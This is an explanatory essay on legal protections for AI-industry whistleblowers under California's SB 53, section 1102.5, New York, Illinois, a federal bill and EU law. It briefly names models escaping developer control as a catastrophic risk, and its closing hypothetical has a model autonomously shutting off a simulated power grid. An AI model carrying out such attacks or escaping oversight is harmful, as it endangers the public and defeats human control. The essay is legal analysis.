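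Callington argued that the lawsuit was meant to stop him from speaking about a matter of public interest. In August 2025 Judge Andrea Wood agreed that the subject was of public interest, but held that whistleblower laws did not protect him from liability for giving confidential information to the press. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), she distinguished his disclosure from reports to government authorities, which may have some protection even when they breach a contract.

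The judge based her decision on contract and public policy, and did not rule on the federal immunity. That immunity would not have helped Callington, because he made his disclosure to a newspaper rather than to an official or a lawyer. The size of his collection also did not help him, but the judge's reasoning would apply equally to someone who gave a reporter a single page.

### What California adds

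Protection from retaliation comes mainly from state law. Under California Labor Code section 1102.5, as reproduced by FindLaw, companies may not ban employees from reporting suspected violations of law or punish them for doing so. An employee may report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. An employer that retaliates may have to pay the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000, in addition to other remedies.

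Section 1102.5 makes an exception for company rules that protect trade secrets, and the exception also covers action against employees who break those rules. Under federal law, an engineer who suspects a violation is immune from a trade secret claim if she reports it to an official in confidence, even if her report contains a trade secret. But her employer could argue that section 1102.5 does not stop it from dismissing her. She can reduce that risk by leaving out the technical details, although an official can more easily ignore a vague report.

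SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, added a second set of protections without that exception. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no law. It also protects a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53's own rules on publication and incident reporting.

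The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a critical safety incident can be the theft of model weights, so the definition might cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court settles the question, an employee may have to decide whether to speak without knowing if she is covered.

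The danger an insider reports must also come from a foreseeable risk, as SB 53 defines it, of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

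The power grid tests show how much the definition leaves out. If a person directs an attack on the grid, the risk is not covered no matter how many people would die, because the model is not acting on its own and the grid is not one of the listed weapons. A model that planned and carried out the same attack unsupervised could meet the definition. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths across separate incidents.

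The law protects a covered employee who reports a danger from a "foreseeable" risk, even if the risk has not materialised. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only after death or injury has occurred, but the text does not support this. Although three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, that term determines who counts as a covered employee, not what she may report.

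A stronger objection, from Luskin (2025) in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is that the threshold is hard to prove and companies will contest every word of it. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, not proof that more than 50 people would die. But she would still have to explain to a judge why she expected a disaster of that size, and AI companies' own experts often disagree about such estimates.

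### Whom a covered employee may tell

A covered employee may take her report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to report to her managers before going to an outside authority. The developer may not make or enforce any contract, including a confidentiality agreement, that prevents these reports.

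The law protects reports to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on the list of recipients for reports of danger. An employee could still report a suspected violation to it under section 1102.5. The law does not protect disclosures to the public, even in an emergency.

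SB 53's protection also concerns retaliation and contracts, and includes no express immunity from trade secret claims. A covered employee who tells the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law could argue that suing her would be forbidden retaliation, and that she broke no duty of confidence because her contract could not bar the report. These are good arguments under California law, but they are less certain against a federal trade secret claim, because the federal immunity requires a suspected violation and a state cannot change that requirement.

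Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. These requirements make it harder for managers to suppress a warning or for directors to claim later that they never heard it.

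An employee who reports anonymously may still be identified. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote a report, and that few people may have access to the channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion and is then identified may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

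### A $10,000 penalty or a "layoff shield"?

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to failures such as publishing a false statement, not to retaliation. The only fixed penalty for retaliation is the $10,000 in section 1102.5. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. As written, the $10,000 penalty applies to violations of section 1102.5, so it may not be available to someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

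The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. The court may also make the company pay her legal fees. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or punitive damages, though other whistleblower laws usually do.

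Opponents thought the law gave employees too much protection. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, called it a "layoff shield", arguing that an employee who expected to lose her job could file a weak complaint and get an injunction that blocked her dismissal for months. It also argued that quarterly briefings to directors would create a paper trail for plaintiffs' lawyers, so companies would focus on protecting themselves instead of improving safety.

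The second concern is plausible, since anything a director reads may later become evidence. The first is weaker, because SB 53 lets a company dismiss a covered employee for conduct unrelated to her claim, even while a temporary injunction is in force. California law already offered similar injunctions to employees who reported violations, and made employers meet the same burden of proof. SB 53 extended these protections to a new kind of report, for a limited group of people at a handful of companies.

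### How publication turns dangers into violations

SB 53 may protect insiders most through the rules it sets for companies. Before 2026, a developer that didn't disclose an alarming test result usually broke no law, so section 1102.5 did not protect an employee who reported it. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to publish its safety documents, misstates its catastrophic risks, ignores its own framework or does not report a critical safety incident. Any employee may report such a violation under section 1102.5, whether or not she works on safety.

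Suppose a company's tests show that its model can give expert help with a biological weapon, but its published summary says the model can't. A salesperson who sees the test result can now report the false summary to California's attorney general without having to estimate how many people the model might kill. Her report also meets the federal trade secret immunity's condition that the disclosure report a suspected violation of law. California has thus in effect widened the federal immunity, though Congress has not amended it.

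If the company publishes the result accurately, it may have broken no law, but the public then knows about the danger and the employee has less to reveal. If the company instead lawfully redacts the important part as a trade secret, the danger itself may not be a violation either, so an employee who is not "covered" may have nothing she can safely report. A redaction that is not necessary to protect a trade secret could be a violation, and employees are among the few people who could recognise such a redaction.

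What an employee can report also depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to testing every model for a certain ability, skipping the test is a violation that an employee can report. She will struggle to identify a violation if the framework only describes the company's general approach, which gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague. An honest disagreement about what a test means may not be a violation either, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

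Ganz and Koch observe in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the moral responsibility the law places on employees is greater than the legal responsibility it places on companies. A developer need not tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger merely because it exists, so raising it may be left to a covered employee. The employee's report may also lead to no action, because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports their office has reviewed, which should give the first evidence of how many people use these protections.

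### Why contractors lost their protection

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) described the bill in April as dealing with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. Governor Newsom's expert group also recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September limited the protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents.

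The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors had no protection if they worked as third parties. AI companies often use outside contractors for this work.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to consider the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi said protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. He wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them "in public or in private". Wiener later said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

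Business groups objected to the whistleblower provisions more generally. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they argued that California already had robust protections tied to illegal conduct, which gave everyone a clear standard. Researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, so a law protecting reports of "specific and substantial danger" would be harder to apply. This is a reasonable objection to a vague standard, but it doesn't explain why the law should protect a report from an employee and not the same report from a contractor.

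Supporters of the early draft thought the change removed too much protection. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, said narrowing the protected group threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said supporters had wanted the protections to be "fairly broad and fairly standard".

Trade secrecy was a weak reason for removing contractors from SB 53. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to competitors or newspapers, and reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests. Contractors already have federal immunity when they confidentially report suspected violations. The change therefore did little to protect secrets, but it made it easier for companies to end the contract of someone who complained. The concerns about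 unfair claims and bad publicity explain the change better, although the public record does not show which argument persuaded Wiener.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing labour law to protect people who report AI dangers. That law is broader than SB 53. It protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. An employee generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including one for imminent and serious danger.

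Illinois similarly protects employees in every industry who believe in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Under either state's law, the employee with the power grid result would not need to show that the model acted without human direction. The danger would still have to be specific, so general unease about the speed of AI development would probably not qualify.

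These state laws address retaliation and do not extend the federal trade secret immunity to disclosures about dangers that break no law. An employee in Chicago could therefore have better job protection than most of her colleagues in San Francisco but face the same uncertainty about a trade secret claim.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. As introduced, it covers reports of AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let somebody steal the technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers. They would need a good-faith belief but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

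Under the bill, which Congress has not passed, someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue in federal court for reinstatement, back pay and damages. A company could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the case into private arbitration. Luskin notes that SB 53 still permits forced arbitration. The bill would fill most of the gaps in California's protection from retaliation, including the one for contractors, but it would not by itself extend the trade secret immunity beyond suspected violations of law.

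### How European law joins the two protections

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. To be protected, they must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may report inside the company or directly to a public authority. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

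The directive covers both retaliation and trade secrets. If a whistleblower meets its conditions and has reasonable grounds to believe that revealing a trade secret is necessary to expose a breach, the disclosure counts as lawful under EU trade secret law. She is also protected from claims for breach of contract, and she cannot sign these rights away. In the United States, each of these protections, if it exists at all, is in a different law.

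European law also allows some disclosures to the press. An insider may usually go public only after she has reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success.

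The disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A company that ignores a grave danger from one of the most capable models has probably committed such a breach, because the AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the United States, the same conduct may be legal.

Disclosures about other dangers may fall under the public-interest exception in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Because the exception covers misconduct and wrongdoing as well as illegal activity, it can protect someone who reveals conduct that is lawful but seriously improper. Article 5 also protects freedom of expression, including media freedom, and necessary disclosures by workers to their representatives. But it is only a defence against trade secret claims, so an employee who relied on it alone could lose her job even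 if she won in court.

### Four people and one test result

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco tests a new model on a copy of a power company's control system. The model, working without supervision, breaks in and shuts off the power in 12 of 20 attempts. A real attack of this kind could plausibly kill more than 50 people. The developer releases the model anyway. Four people know the result: a safety researcher, a product engineer, an evaluator working as an independent contractor, and another product engineer who left last month. All four have signed confidentiality agreements.

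What they may safely report depends on what the company published. In one version of the story, the company accurately warns in its summary that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, but the four think the safeguards are inadequate. The company has broken no law, and the details of the test remain confidential. In the other version, the company states in its summary that the model failed every attempt.

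| Who | The summary is accurate, but the danger is serious | The summary is false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | May tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a responsible colleague. Protected from retaliation, but with no clear immunity from a federal trade secret claim | May also tell other government agencies. Protected from retaliation and immune from trade secret claims if she reports in confidence |
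| Product engineer | No clear protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | May tell a government agency or a manager. Protected from retaliation, unless the trade secret exception applies, and immune for confidential reports to officials |
| Contracted evaluator | No clear protection | May tell an official in confidence. Immune from trade secret claims, but with no protection if the company ends the contract |
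| Former product engineer | No clear protection | May tell an official in confidence. Immune from trade secret claims, though the company might still sue for breach of contract |

If the summary is false, the product engineer is safest reporting that the company published a false statement about a test that the model had passed in 12 of 20 attempts. She should leave out how the testers built the copy of the control system, since that may well be a trade secret and she may not need it to show that the summary is false. The safety researcher can explain the test more freely, because SB 53 has no trade secret exception.

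The evaluator may understand the result best but has the weakest position. A company that ended the contract after the evaluator made a report might never have to justify its decision, and the evaluator would probably also lose access to future models. A contractor who had worked full time for the company for years could argue in court that she was really an employee.

The former engineer no longer has a job to lose, so a lawsuit is the main threat. If the company sued for breach of contract over a report to the attorney general, a judge might refuse to enforce the agreement on public policy grounds, but the engineer couldn't count on that. A former safety researcher would have another argument, because SB 53 forbids developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting.

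All four can first ask a lawyer whether the summary is misleading, even if it turns out not to be, because the federal immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer to investigate a suspected violation. None can rely on these American laws if they give the result to a journalist, whichever version is true. If they worked in the EU and the company had also misled the AI Office about the test, all four could report it with protection from retaliation. If the authorities then failed to act in time, the four could take it to a newspaper.
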